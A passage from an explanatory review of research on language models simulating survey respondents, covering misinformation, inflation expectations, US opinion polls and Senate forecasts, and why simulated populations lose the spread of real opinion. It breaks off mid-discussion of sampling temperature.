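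The surveys covered 486 Americans on health, 377 Americans on climate change and 708 South Koreans on the politics of the pandemic. One claim was that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals, and another was that one eruption of Mount Etna releases more carbon dioxide than all human activity. Choi and colleagues used unusually detailed personas, which included attitudes such as political leaning and trust in science, habits such as social media use, and information about the people each participant discussed things with. The models rated each claim's accuracy and, in a separate prompt, how willing the person would be to share it.

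The simulated answers roughly followed the human distributions and correlated moderately with individual answers, though no model or prompt did best throughout. The health claims, at least, were a fairly easy test, because a model that rejected all of them would have been more or less right. Real participants gave the Bluetooth claim an average of 1.33 on a scale from 1 (inaccurate) to 7 (accurate), and three of the other four claims averaged below 2.6. The exception was a claim that most generic sunscreens contain benzene, which averaged 3.75. Claims like this one are a better test of whether a simulation can reproduce real doubt.

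The relationships between answers were much further off.

| | Health | Climate | Pandemic politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between belief and sharing, people | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Correlation between belief and sharing, simulation | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Variation in belief that the persona explains, people | 7% | 10% | 23% |
| Variation in belief that the persona explains, simulation | 83% | 76% | 74% |

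Real people sometimes share a claim they doubt because it is funny or shows which side they are on. The simulated people almost always shared the claims they believed and did not share the others. Their personas also predicted their beliefs more closely than social scientists ever see in real data.

Some of this gap probably arises because Choi and colleagues averaged the answers of all their models before calculating these figures, which removes random variation. If they had interviewed each real participant twenty times and used the average, the human answers would have looked more predictable too. We therefore can't tell from the table how much any single model exaggerates.

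Averaging is less likely to explain why the simulation neglected social ties. When Choi and colleagues left the participants' discussion partners out of the statistical model, it became worse at predicting the real answers but hardly any worse at predicting the simulated ones. Almost all its power to predict the simulated answers came from attitudes and habits. In their written reasoning, the language models mentioned trust in science and political leaning particularly often. A search of the OLMo models' open training data turned up passages that connect misinformation with trust in science, social media use and health literacy. Choi and colleagues treat this as exploratory evidence, since finding such passages doesn't show that they caused the simulated answers.

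The exaggeration may not be general, either. *Beyond the Mean*, a 2026 paper that used a survey on COVID-19 misinformation, reports that the links between people's characteristics and their simulated answers were too weak. The averaging might explain part of the disagreement, as might differences in the personas or the models.

### Expected inflation

A question about next year's inflation has no correct answer yet, but households' answers are far from both official statistics and published forecasts. Central banks follow these answers closely because expectations affect wages and spending. Some researchers have started to simulate these answers. For example, Utama, Andina and Oktavia used 5,400 GPT-4 personas to study how new information changes what Indonesian households expect (*Effects of Information Treatments on Household Inflation Expectations in Indonesia*).

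The median household's inflation expectations can look well informed, but a simulation that matched only the median would miss the households that expect prices to fall. Armantier, Koşar and colleagues (2026), in *Three Stylized Facts About Inflation Expectations During the 2021-23 Inflation Surge*, report that median expectations in the New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations stayed at around 2.8% from 2014 to 2021. By June 2022, the median for the year ahead had risen by more than four percentage points. At the same time, the share of households that expected prices to fall over the medium and long term increased sharply.

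The best evidence that simulated respondents' inflation expectations vary too little comes from *Can LLMs Replace Survey Respondents?* (Towards Data Science, 2026), in which Ami Dalloul, of the University of Duisburg-Essen, and a co-author summarise their joint paper. In 2020, people's answers to the New York Fed's survey ranged from about −25% to +27%, with a median of around 3%. Llama 3's median was within a percentage point of the human one, but 95% of its simulated respondents fell within a two-point range. The researchers also tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and a larger Llama 3 on this survey and two others. Between 44% and 70% of the human answers were more than three points away from the most common answer, compared with almost none of the simulated ones.

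The answers stayed in the same narrow range even when the researchers gave the models detailed personas based on census data, told them they had no knowledge of events after June 2018, and instructed them not to look up statistics. Dalloul and the co-author think that the models are recalling official figures and press reports from their training text, and that an instruction to ignore these is too weak to prevent it.

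Another possible explanation is that the model gives each simulated person the average for their demographic group. Goldfayn Frank (2026) pointed out in slides for a European Central Bank conference that age, income, education and similar traits explain very little of the variation in people's inflation expectations. Such a model would therefore produce far too little spread even if its training data contained no official figures.

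Rillo, of Yale University, found that models don't even reproduce the differences between demographic groups. The links between demographics and expected inflation were about a tenth as strong in the simulated answers as in the New York Fed's survey. In the real survey, most of the variation comes from lasting differences between people, some of whom always expect higher inflation than others. In the simulated answers, most of it came from the date of the survey, with respondents' expectations tending to rise and fall together from month to month.

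### Making a model forget the figures

If remembered statistics make the model's answers cluster, removing those statistics from the model should make the answers vary more. Dalloul and a co-author tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, which researchers can retrain because its weights are public. They selected the monthly consumer price index and the published average expectations from two household surveys, and used two methods to make the model "unlearn" them. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the chosen text, so the model becomes worse at predicting it. Negative preference optimisation treats the text as a bad answer and makes it less likely than it was in a reference copy of the model, with a limit on how strongly it can push the model away from the text.

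| | Exactly the most common answer | More than three points away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 92% | 0% |
| After gradient ascent | 24% | 43% |
| After negative preference optimisation | 37% | 43% |
| New York Fed survey, 2020 | | 44% |

After retraining, the share of distant answers almost matched the human share, which no prompt had achieved. The retrained models' answers still bunched together more than people's did, and their averages were slightly too high. But the result shows that a small language model can produce a wider range of answers than prompting alone had produced.

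This result is weaker evidence that memorised figures caused the narrow range. While the model was unlearning the official statistics, the researchers also trained it on individual survey answers to preserve its general abilities. Those answers vary widely, and the model could have learned the spread from them. Gradient ascent can also damage a model more broadly, and a damaged model may give scattered answers for reasons unrelated to inflation. It would help to compare the model with one trained on the survey answers without any unlearning, and with one that had unlearned unrelated figures, but the Towards Data Science article describes neither comparison.

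The researchers also created 30,000 personas to repeat an earlier experiment in which real Americans stated their expected inflation, read a piece of economic information and answered again. After gradient ascent, the personas' initial expectations had roughly the right average and spread, but were highest among graduates and people with high incomes, contrary to the human pattern. With negative preference optimisation, the model's answers barely differed between demographic groups and did not change at all in response to the information, even though this model had matched the spread of the 2020 survey as well as the gradient ascent model had.

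The original Llama did not react to the information either, but it did after gradient ascent. In the largest group of simulated people, about 80% of the sample, four kinds of news about inflation and monetary policy lowered inflation expectations by roughly as much as they had among real people. This suggests that restoring the spread can improve what happens later in a simulation. A realistic spread is not enough, though, because only one of the two methods had this effect.

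Other researchers have had more success without retraining. In *LLM Survey Framework*, Wu, Xi and Xie (2025) simulated a series of experiments on inflation expectations and recovered effects comparable to the human ones at a thousandth of the cost. Each effect is a difference between averages, so a simulation can reproduce it even if the simulated respondents are far too alike. The researchers also extended the simulated survey back to 1990, and for those years it is hard to rule out that a model draws on what it has read about later inflation.

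One way to avoid the memory problem is to use a model trained before the events in question. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, before British inflation rose sharply. In *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025) had the model answer the Bank of England's household survey for late 2022 and early 2023. The prompts for February 2023 stated that food prices had risen by 17%, restaurant prices by 9.8%, energy prices by about 88% and everything else by about 5%. The prompts did not include the overall rate, which was 9.2%.

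The model's averages for demographic groups were often in line with the survey, but they were closer to the official statistics than real people's answers were. The model can't have memorized figures from after its training, so it must have estimated them from the price information in the prompt and its general knowledge of inflation. Removing official figures from a model's memory might therefore not be enough if the prompt contains enough information to work them out. Memory could still be the cause in the Llama tests, where the relevant figures were in the training text.

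Anesti and colleagues also adjusted the temperature on the 2022 survey and then tested the model on the 2023 one. The model matched the overall distribution of answers quite well, but its match with individual respondents remained weak. Extra randomness can produce the missing high and low answers, but it doesn't assign them to the respondents who gave them.

Newer models, given much more information, have not solved this either. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 32 prediction tasks from six American household surveys. The prompts described each household and included its earlier answers and recent economic figures. Most models predicted amounts and categories better than a simple rule that repeats the household's last answer. On questions about probabilities, such as the chances that inflation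 would fall within various ranges, no model beat the rule. In the main set of these tasks, about 27% of households gave exactly the same probabilities as the time before, and the models underestimated how persistent such beliefs are.

Huang and colleagues found that the models did just as well on survey data released after their training as on older data, so the successful predictions probably didn't depend on memorised survey answers. For the probability questions, a household's last recorded answer would still have been a better starting belief than anything the models produced.

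## American opinion polls: familiar questions against new ones

Pollsters have published thousands of results on how Americans feel about Donald Trump, and language models' training data includes many of them. There is far less polling on other questions, such as whether cities should keep rules that block new apartments. American polls are therefore a good test of whether simulated respondents can estimate opinions that nobody has measured yet, the case where simulation would be most useful.

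Pew's digital-twin experiment of September 2026 compared synthetic surveys with high-quality polls of the American public. The researchers looked separately at timely and topical questions, factual knowledge, diversity of opinion and how much results varied between models. Smith reports a poor match, and the errors were especially large for Republicans and Black adults. Because each twin copied a real person's traits, the mismatch probably came from the opinions the models gave the twins rather than from a wrong mix of people.

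Both the nearly universal answers and the exaggerated group differences in Pew's results would follow if a model gave most members of a group that group's typical answer. When the typical answer is the same in every group, almost the whole simulated sample would give it, and when it differs, the groups would appear further apart than they really are.

Pew's reputation depends on interviewing real people, and it does not use AI to create or model public opinion (Deane 2026, *How Pew Research Center Is – and Is Not – Using AI in Our Work*). Verasight, a polling firm that has run a longer series of comparisons, sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial reason to find fault with simulated ones. But it publishes its prompts and question wording, and some of its results are quite favourable to the simulations.

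### From presidential approval to zoning rules

Verasight's first test used a June 2025 survey of 1,500 American adults. For *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, Morris (2025) turned each respondent's demographics, ideology and party into a persona and asked several OpenAI models for the answer that person would most likely give. The average error per answer option ranged from 4 to 23 percentage points depending on the model. GPT-4o-mini did best, with these results on two questions:

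| | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Approve of Trump's performance | 42% | 39% |
| Disapprove | 55% | 60% |
| Don't know | 3% | 0% |
| Limit local zoning rules to build more homes | 28% | 59% |
| Keep the rules unchanged | 43% | 41% |
| Don't know | 29% | 0% |

The simulated approval figures are fairly close to the real ones, but the zoning result is reversed. Even among those with an opinion, 61% of real respondents wanted to keep the rules, compared with 41% of simulated ones.

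One question about zoning may not be representative, so Morris and Leff (2026) tested many more in *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* Pollsters and market researchers submitted questions, which Verasight put to 2,000 adults and to GPT-5.2 personas of the same people. Over 52 single-answer questions, the average error per option was 14.5 points, with 12.1 for politics and 23.4 for health care. The errors were smallest on questions that divide the parties, such as whether it is acceptable to restrict Black Lives Matter protests (2.5 points). They were largest on questions about personal experience and working life, such as whether the respondent had received inadequate medical care (30 points) or whether employers respect online degrees (33 points).

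The model did so badly on questions that let people tick several answers that Morris and Leff left them out of these averages. It never chose one option that people chose 40% of the time.

The best results came from a more elaborate system called THESEUS, which Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) describe in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* They drew 1,000 simulated people, or agents, from census records. They used statistical models trained on about 15,000 Verasight interviews to assign each agent a party, an ideology, a 2024 vote and other traits that the census doesn't record. GPT-5.4 estimated how likely each agent was to give each answer. They then weighted the agents so that their demographics matched the census and their political traits matched Verasight's surveys.

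Across 16 questions, the average error was 6.6 points. Averaging makes the error look smaller on questions with many options, because it is spread over more answers. The last column shows the total variation distance, which is each question's average error multiplied by its number of options and divided by two.

| Question | Options | Average error per option (points) | Answers that would have to change (calculated) |
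|---|---|---|---|
| Party preferred for Congress | 3 | 1.8 | 3% |
| Trump's performance | 3 | 2.1 | 3% |
| Is the military operation in Iran a good use of tax money? | 3 | 4.6 | 7% |
| New tariffs | 5 | 5.3 | 13% |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 3 | 8.8 | 13% |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 3 | 9.2 | 14% |
| Tax cuts or social spending | 4 | 11.0 | 22% |
| Considering a third-party candidate | 5 | 10.1 | 25% |
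| How much people had heard about the US strike in Venezuela | 5 | 12.8 | 32% |

The first two results are impressive. A random poll of 1,000 people would miss Trump's ratings by about one point per option through chance alone. On Venezuela, though, nearly a third of the simulated answers would have to change to match the poll. The strike took place in January 2026, after GPT-5.4's training data ended, so the data contained nothing about how much attention the strike received.

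Giving the agents current news made the estimates worse on most questions, because the agents treated the briefing as an instruction about how to answer and gave more similar answers. Asking the model to reason step by step about each agent cut the average error from about 8.0 points to 6.7.

Some of the remaining error comes from the statistical models, which sometimes assigned agents the wrong politics. Morris and colleagues found that the assigned traits missed the real distributions by 3.6 points on average, and they attributed the other 3.0 points to GPT-5.4. That subtraction is too simple, because the 3.6 points measure errors in traits such as party and ideology, and those errors could have a large effect on one of the 16 questions and hardly any on another.

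### The missing "don't know" answers

In the zoning test, 29% of real respondents answered "don't know", but no simulated respondents did. The prompt probably contributed, because it was a request for each persona's most likely answer. If every persona had a 29% chance of being undecided and a higher chance of taking one side, "don't know" would never be the most likely answer.

For a simulated debate, leaving out undecided people is a more serious error than misstating approval by a few points. Almost three in ten of the people a zoning campaign would reach have no settled view, and they may be the easiest to persuade, but the simulated public includes none of them.

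THESEUS produced "don't know" answers because the researchers requested them in the prompt, specifying a range of 2–5% for familiar questions such as presidential approval and 18–35% for questions about obscure policies. A realistic share of undecided agents would therefore mainly show that the researchers had guessed these ranges well.

The instruction may also have caused some of the errors on less familiar topics. It listed DC statehood, budget trade-offs, third-party reform and deportation policy as topics that many Americans had never considered. That is hard to believe of deportation, which was a central promise of Trump's campaign. These topics account for four of the five largest errors. The researchers may have listed them because they are difficult, or the model may have made too many agents undecided because of the instruction. Running the same agents without the instruction would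 show which explanation is right.

### Larger errors inside groups

In Verasight's first test, the average error for racial and age groups was 8 points. This was twice the error for the whole sample, where opposite errors partly cancel. In GPT-4o-mini's simulated responses, 85% of Black adults disapproved of Trump, compared with 70% in the survey. Morris and Leff later summarized that test and reported an average subgroup error of 10 points, with the largest errors at 30 points.

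With THESEUS, the largest errors were for party groups: 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. Simulated Democrats leaned too little to the left and simulated Republicans too little to the right, whereas Pew found exaggerated differences.

This disagreement probably has more to do with the methods than with the American public. THESEUS asked for probabilities, so the model could give a Republican a 75% chance of approving of something instead of choosing "approve". Using separate statistical models to assign the agents' party, ideology and past vote may matter too, because it could have produced too many unusual combinations, such as very liberal Republicans. A language model that answered sensibly for each of these agents would still make the parties look too similar.

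The models also struggle to simulate real people with unusual combinations of traits. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, compared 18 models with a large American election survey. The models relied heavily on party, whatever the issue, and did much worse for uncommon groups such as Black Republicans. This undermines a common argument for simulated respondents, that they can stand in for people pollsters struggle to find. Changing the order of the facts in the persona could also shift an overall result by ten points or more.

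### Why more agents don't help

Verasight barely reduced the error by adding more THESEUS agents, although interviewing more people makes a real poll more precise. When it increased the number of agents from 500 to 5,000, the average topline error fell from 6.8 points to 6.7.

The error of an estimate has two parts, which add up when squared:

typical error² = bias² + chance error²

The bias is the error that would remain with an unlimited sample. Only the chance error shrinks as the sample grows. Suppose 50% of real people support a policy but each agent has a 57% chance of supporting it, so the bias is 7 points. With 500 agents, the chance error is about 2.2 points, so the typical error is √(7² + 2.2²), or 7.3 points. With 5,000 agents, the chance error drops to 0.7 points, but the typical error is still 7.0 points because adding agents only brings the estimate closer to 57%.

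Verasight averaged the answers of a GPT model and a Claude model, and the overall error hardly changed. Adding a second model could help if its bias were in the opposite direction from the first model's.

### Fourteen Senate races

Most of these comparisons use questions whose answers, or earlier versions of them, could have been in the training text. An election that hasn't happened yet avoids part of this problem. For Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, Morris, Leff and Enns simulated 1,000 voters in each of 14 states with competitive races and finalized their forecasts five weeks before election day. GPT-6 Sol estimated each simulated voter's probability of backing each side.

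| | Simulated voters | Polling averages from the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the two parties (points) | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average lean towards Republicans (points) | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The polls did slightly better, but 14 races are too few to draw any conclusion from one extra correct winner. The formula for bias and chance gives a typical error of about 6.0 points for the simulation and 5.1 for the polls once the average lean is removed. So most of the polls' advantage came from their smaller overall lean rather than from more accurate estimates of how the states differed.

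The lean towards Republicans is surprising if one expects language models to favour the left, but it may have come from the set-up. The researchers matched their simulated population to the 2024 election, which Trump won, so a model that assumed most people would stick with their party would miss a later swing to the Democrats. The errors were largest for young voters, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024, for whom past politics is a poor guide. Comparing the model's forecast with one that repeated each state's 2024 result would show how much the language model added.

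Most demographic divides among the simulated voters also ran in the right direction but were too small. This again differs from Pew's finding and fits the results from THESEUS, whose method the Senate test extended.

### How many real people a model is worth

Percentage-point errors don't tell a pollster how many interviews a simulation could replace. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, therefore express accuracy in real people. A model is worth r respondents if, over a set of questions, its average squared error equals that of r people drawn at random:

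r = V / G

G is the model's average squared error and V is the variance of one person's answer, share × (1 − share), both summed over the answer options. On a question that splits people 50/50, V is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If a model misses both shares by 10 points, G is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, and its estimate is as accurate as a poll of 0.5 / 0.02 = 25 people.

Bang and colleagues asked sixteen models to estimate the percentages directly, without web search. One set of 246 questions came from five weekly Economist/YouGov polls in October and early November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, the best model, was worth 31 respondents overall. It was worth 75 on the 38 questions that appeared in more than one weekly report and 28 on the 208 that appeared only once.

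When the true share is 50%, the standard error of a random sample of r respondents is 50/√r points. That gives 5.8 points for 75 respondents and 9.4 points for 28. With 28 respondents, the poll result could easily fall anywhere between 31% and 69%.

These are averages, and the model's accuracy varied widely between questions. On an older set of 961 questions from seven survey programmes, its answers were as accurate on average as asking 23 people. On half of those questions, they were as accurate as asking at least 59. The average is lower because the worst tenth of the questions produced half of the total squared error. A researcher with a new question can't know in advance whether it belongs to that tenth.

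Asking other models gives little warning of a model's errors. When Claude Fable 5.2 missed a share by more than five points, the second-best model erred in the same direction 93% of the time. All sixteen models combined were worth 25 respondents on the older questions, only two more than the best model alone. Simulating individuals didn't help either. With answers averaged across sixteen personas per question, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 22 respondents and GPT-6.1 Sol fell from 20 to 16.

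A model's estimates for a group can even be less accurate than assuming that the group answers like the public as a whole. For men and women, that assumption would be as accurate as surveying 179 people from the group, because the two sexes give similar answers to most questions. The best model's direct estimates were only as accurate as surveying 34. The assumption requires a real survey of the whole public, but the comparison shows that the model's main mistake was about the overall level of opinion, and that it repeated this mistake for both sexes.

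### Recalled polls or easier questions?

The gap between 75 and 28 respondents could mean that the model is reproducing published results from its training data. That data can't have included the results it was estimating, because Claude models report that their training data ends in June 2026. But it could have included earlier answers to the same questions, which predict new results very well. In the weekly polls, the previous result for a repeated question, usually about 12 days old, was worth 286 respondents. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, answers from 2016 and 2018 were still worth 75 respondents as predictions of those from 2021 and 2022. A model that only reproduced polls from the spring could plausibly be worth 75 respondents in the autumn.

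Some models do seem to memorise toplines. On 21 older questions from the General Social Survey, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents and GPT-6 Astra 56, though the two were almost level on the whole set of 961 questions. Both models were given the same 21 questions, so question difficulty can't explain such a large gap between them. Memorisation could explain it, though 21 questions is a small sample.

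Repeated questions may also be easier for a model that has memorized no polls. Pollsters keep asking about the president and voting, and party predicts those answers extremely well. Morris and colleagues say that party, ideology and past vote account for over 95% of the variation in presidential approval. The researchers had weighted THESEUS to have about the right number of Republicans and Democrats, so the model needed little more than the fact that Republicans like Trump to get his approval nearly right.

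Several of Verasight's results support this explanation. GPT-4o-mini's training data ended by September 2024, before Trump's second term, but the model came within about 4 points of his ratings in June 2025. It could have drawn on polls from his first term, so this isn't decisive. A question about visiting "Trump Land", a theme park that doesn't exist, is better evidence. Presumably no pollster had asked about it before, yet GPT-5.2's average error was only 3.8 points. In the Senate races, an 8.3-point error in the margin is only about 4 points in each party's share of the vote, and no model could have learned those results in training.

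Bang and colleagues also removed 16 regularly repeated questions, such as presidential approval, from a separate set of 250 new poll questions. The best model was worth 49 respondents before the removal and 48 after. With so few questions removed, the average would have changed little even if the model had been far more accurate on them, so this is only weak evidence that repetition hardly matters.

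Party seems to explain Verasight's good results better than memory does, because the results were also good on questions that nobody had asked before. Memory may well make the strongest models more accurate, especially when they estimate a percentage directly and could answer with a remembered figure. Neither party nor memory explains why the THESEUS estimate on deportation was off by 9.2 points, since the issue divides the parties and pollsters often ask about it. The error was perhaps due to the instruction about "don't know" answers.

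A stronger test would use repeated questions on which opinion has moved since the model's training data ended. A model that relied on memory would give a result close to the old figure. Another useful test would compare repeated and new questions that divide the parties equally. If the model were still more accurate on the repeated questions, the difference would be hard to attribute to partisan divisions.

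## One best guess per person against the spread of a population

Even a model with perfectly accurate information about public opinion could produce the wrong starting distribution if it gave each persona the most likely answer for someone of that description.

In a hypothetical population with equal numbers of young and old people, 60% of the young and 45% of the old support a policy. If a model estimates both figures correctly but gives each persona its group's majority answer, every young persona supports the policy and every old persona opposes it. The table compares these answers with those of a model that draws each persona's answer at random, using the right probability for its group.

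| | Support among the young | Support among the old | Topline | Gap between groups | Individuals predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 60% | 45% | 52.5% | 15 points | |
| Likeliest answers | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100 points | 57.5% |
| Random draws | 60% | 45% | 52.5% | 15 points | 51.25% |

When each simulated person gives their likeliest answer, the overall result moves by only 2.5 points, which a pollster would hardly notice, but a mild difference between generations becomes total. Age explains about 2% of the variation in opinion among the real people and all of it in the simulation.

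Yet the likeliest answers predict individuals better than random draws do. They are right for 60% of the young and 55% of the old, or 57.5% overall. A random draw is right when the person and the persona both support the policy or both oppose it. The chance of that is 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% for the young and 0.45² + 0.55² = 50.5% for the old, which averages 51.25%. A researcher who chooses between models by counting correct individual answers would therefore choose the one that represents the population less accurately.

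The overall result is about right in this example only because the two groups' majorities are on opposite sides. If 55% of the old supported the policy, simulated support would be 100%, while actual support would be 57.5%.

More information about each person would ease the conflict. If the model were given everyone's vote on the policy, the most likely answer would always be correct, and so would the spread. Demographics provide much less information. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) gives the example of two 67-year-old white women, one of whom eats 800 kilocalories in a day and the other 2,200. If their profiles are otherwise the same, a model cannot tell them apart.

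### The same persona, fifty times over

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) tested how much a persona's answer varies. GPT-4o answered 20 Pew survey questions as each of five personas, 50 times per combination of question and persona. In 57 of the 100 combinations, the model gave the same answer every time, and in 80 it gave one answer more than 90% of the time.

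On a larger set of 100 questions, with 100 personas each, the total variation distance from Pew's results was 0.46. Copying the personas from people who had answered each question did not reduce the distance, which was 0.48.

Sensible guessing can't fully explain this, because GPT-4o also kept giving the same answer when there was no best guess. Jang and colleagues told it to answer 1 half the time and 5 half the time, and it answered 1 in all 200 calls. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls. Its answers did depend on the instructions. With a target of 70% A and 30% B, it always answered A, and when they swapped the percentages, it always answered B.

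How strongly a model favours one number varies a good deal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose 47 in every call, but GPT-5.4's most common answer, 73, came up only 11% of the time. Jang and colleagues also found that post-trained models were worse at drawing at random than the base models they came from. So a simulated population can lose its spread either because the researcher asked for a prediction instead of a random draw, or because the model can't make a random draw when asked.

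### Better guesses, worse populations

The drawback of best guesses is visible in real purchases even without a language model. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Averages*, used an unpublished 2010 experiment in which 52 Koreans in their twenties shopped for three brands of instant noodles under 12 promotions. They built one artificial predictor that always names the most popular brand under each promotion, and another that ignores the promotions and always repeats the overall market shares.

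Moon and colleagues compared the predictions with the real choices using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common. The predictor that always identified the most popular brand scored 0.216, while the one that didn't use the promotions scored 0.074. The second was closer to the real choices because it included customers of the other two brands, whom the first left out.

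Five of the ten language models beat both predictors on brand choice, the best with a divergence of 0.014. But the prompts included each person's own preferences for the three brands as percentages, which supplied much of the spread. The models did worse on the number of packs of noodles people bought. Repeating the overall human distribution gave a Wasserstein distance of 0.64 packs, against 1.47 for the best model. About 95% of the real participants' decisions were to buy something, and four models bought under every promotion. Those four had an average error of under five percentage points, but they reproduced none of the decisions not to buy.

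Asking the models to write out their reasoning first made the match slightly worse. Averaged over all tasks, divergence rose from 0.264 with no reasoning to 0.290 with structured reasoning. Moon and colleagues suggest that writing a justification commits the model to one answer. Verasight's simulated voters did better with step-by-step reasoning, but Verasight asked for probabilities, so the model had no single answer to commit to.

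In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compared the two kinds of request. They gave four models the demographics of real participants in the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey, about a hundred people per question. In one prompt, they asked the model to predict the person's answer. In the other, they asked for the probability of every option and counted the most likely one as the prediction.

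| | Single answer | Stated probabilities | Demographic lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey: divergence from people | 0.056–0.090 | 0.011–0.023 | |
| General Social Survey: individuals predicted correctly | 50–59% | 51–59% | 59% |
| World Values Survey: divergence from people | 0.23–0.38 | 0.037–0.046 | |
| World Values Survey: individuals predicted correctly | 17–25% | 27–28% | 39% |

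The figures for stated probabilities on the World Values Survey leave out Llama 3.1 8B because 85% of its replies were unusable. The lookup table returns the most common answer among other real people with similar demographics.

Asking for probabilities brought the simulated population much closer to the real one and barely reduced accuracy. In the worked example, losing the spread came with better predictions of individuals, but these models lost the spread and still did no better than the lookup table. On the General Social Survey, an ordinary logistic regression reached 62% accuracy, three percentage points above the best language model.

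The single answers also tied opinions far too closely to identity. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but they explained up to 67% in the simulation. On the General Social Survey, Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated the role of demographics at least as much when it gave probabilities as when it gave single answers, so it must also have overestimated how much the groups differ.

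Prompts can also affect individual and population accuracy differently. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) had three models predict how 340 participants in the 2022 General Social Survey had answered two questions about vaccines. The profiles listed age, sex, education, income, religion and political party. The six prompts differed in where party appeared and whether the text was conversational or looked like a formal survey record.

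They scored individual answers with weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large misses most. Agreement rose in 23 of 24 comparisons between prompts, but only seven of the increases remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The effects on the distribution of answers were less uniform. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the formal prompts raised agreement on the question about confidence in federal vaccine oversight by 0.046 on average, but moved the distribution 0.036 scale steps further from the real one. The same style of prompt moved the distributions of GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash closer to the real one.

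This was the exception. Of the 17 clear changes in distributional fit, 15 were improvements. Nor did Claude's higher score come from better guesses, because of how weighted kappa works:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error if predictions and answers were unrelated)

The denominator grows when the predictions are more spread out or their average is further from the real one, so the score can rise even if the errors don't shrink. Claude's average squared error went up slightly. The study is good evidence that researchers have to check individuals and distributions separately, but it doesn't demonstrate the trade-off in the worked example.

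Huang and Lee also fitted a conventional statistical model to the same six traits and used it to predict each person's most likely answer. The distribution of its predictions was 0.16 steps from the real one on vaccine safety and 0.08 on federal oversight, compared with 0.38 to 0.67 and 0.18 to 0.48 for the language models under the basic prompt. The statistical model had the advantage of learning from real answers to these questions. Still, its results show that one guess per person need not distort a population as badly as the language models did, and that much of their error came from guessing wrong. In the real survey, 4% of respondents disagreed that vaccines are safe, whereas GPT-5.4-mini's simulated respondents all agreed and 34% of Claude's disagreed.

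In a broader comparison, *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on party preference, immigration, religion and reactions to the collapse of shares in Luckin Coffee, a Chinese coffee chain. Longer profiles generally made individual predictions more accurate, with diminishing returns, but the simulated population sometimes became less accurate at the same time. This also suggests that individual and population accuracy need separate checks.

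### Describing opinion and sampling from it

Meister and colleagues use the term "knowledge-to-simulation gap" for the difference between how well a model can describe a group's views and how well it can simulate them. They asked five models for the views of groups such as Democrats or Black Americans on political questions, questions from international value surveys, and recent books. Each model either estimated the percentage of the group that would give each answer or wrote thirty answers whose distribution should have matched the group's. The gap is the percentage increase in total variation distance from the group's actual distribution when the model writes answers instead of percentages.

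The error was larger when the models wrote strings of answers than when they gave percentages, and the increase ranged from 9% for GPT-3.5 to 44% for Anthropic's Opus. Opus gave the most accurate percentages of the five models, with an average distance of 0.226, but its strings of answers missed by 0.325. Even the good percentages were not very accurate. On the American questions and the books, people who guessed the percentages missed by 0.250 and GPT-4 missed by 0.204.

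Writing a string of thirty answers is also easier than producing a silicon sample, because the model can see the answers it has already given and balance them. A silicon sample normally uses a separate call for each person, so the model can't see its earlier answers. Jang and colleagues varied the length of the list and found that a list of one failed as badly as separate calls. With two answers, the error fell by about half or more on three of four tests, and with ten it nearly vanished. The order of the answers was almost identical from one list to the next, so the model was composing a list with the right proportions rather than drawing at random.

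The difference can be extreme when a question has many possible answers. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B where passengers from Indianapolis fly. The model named two different airports across 300 separate requests for one destination, but 35 when asked once for the whole distribution.

Describing the distribution can be more accurate than simulating individuals even on topics the model knows less well. On the 25 Pew questions that GPT-4o described worst, its stated percentages missed by 0.34, while its personas missed by 0.49. Training can reverse this pattern. In *BehaviorBench*, Centaur-70B, a model specialised in human behaviour, ranked second at simulating individual answers but last at describing the distribution.

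A researcher who needs individual answers can have the model give a probability for each persona, then draw the answer with an ordinary random number generator. Meister and colleagues recommend such an outside sampler for models with a large gap. In the worked example, it would restore the 60% and the 45% but lower individual accuracy to 51.25%.

### What a higher temperature can and cannot repair

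Raising the temperature looks like a simpler way to get varied answers. A language model gives each option a score, and the temperature T controls how strongly the scores affect the choice:

probability of an option ∝ e^(score / T)

With two options, the favourite is e^(gap / T) times as likely as the other, where the gap is the difference between their scores and T is the temperature. The effect of raising the temperature therefore depends on the size of the gap.

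| Gap between the scores | Share of the second answer at T = 1 | At T = 2 | Temperature needed for a 70/30 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 38% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 12% | 4.7 |
| 14 | 0.00008% | 0.09% | 17 |

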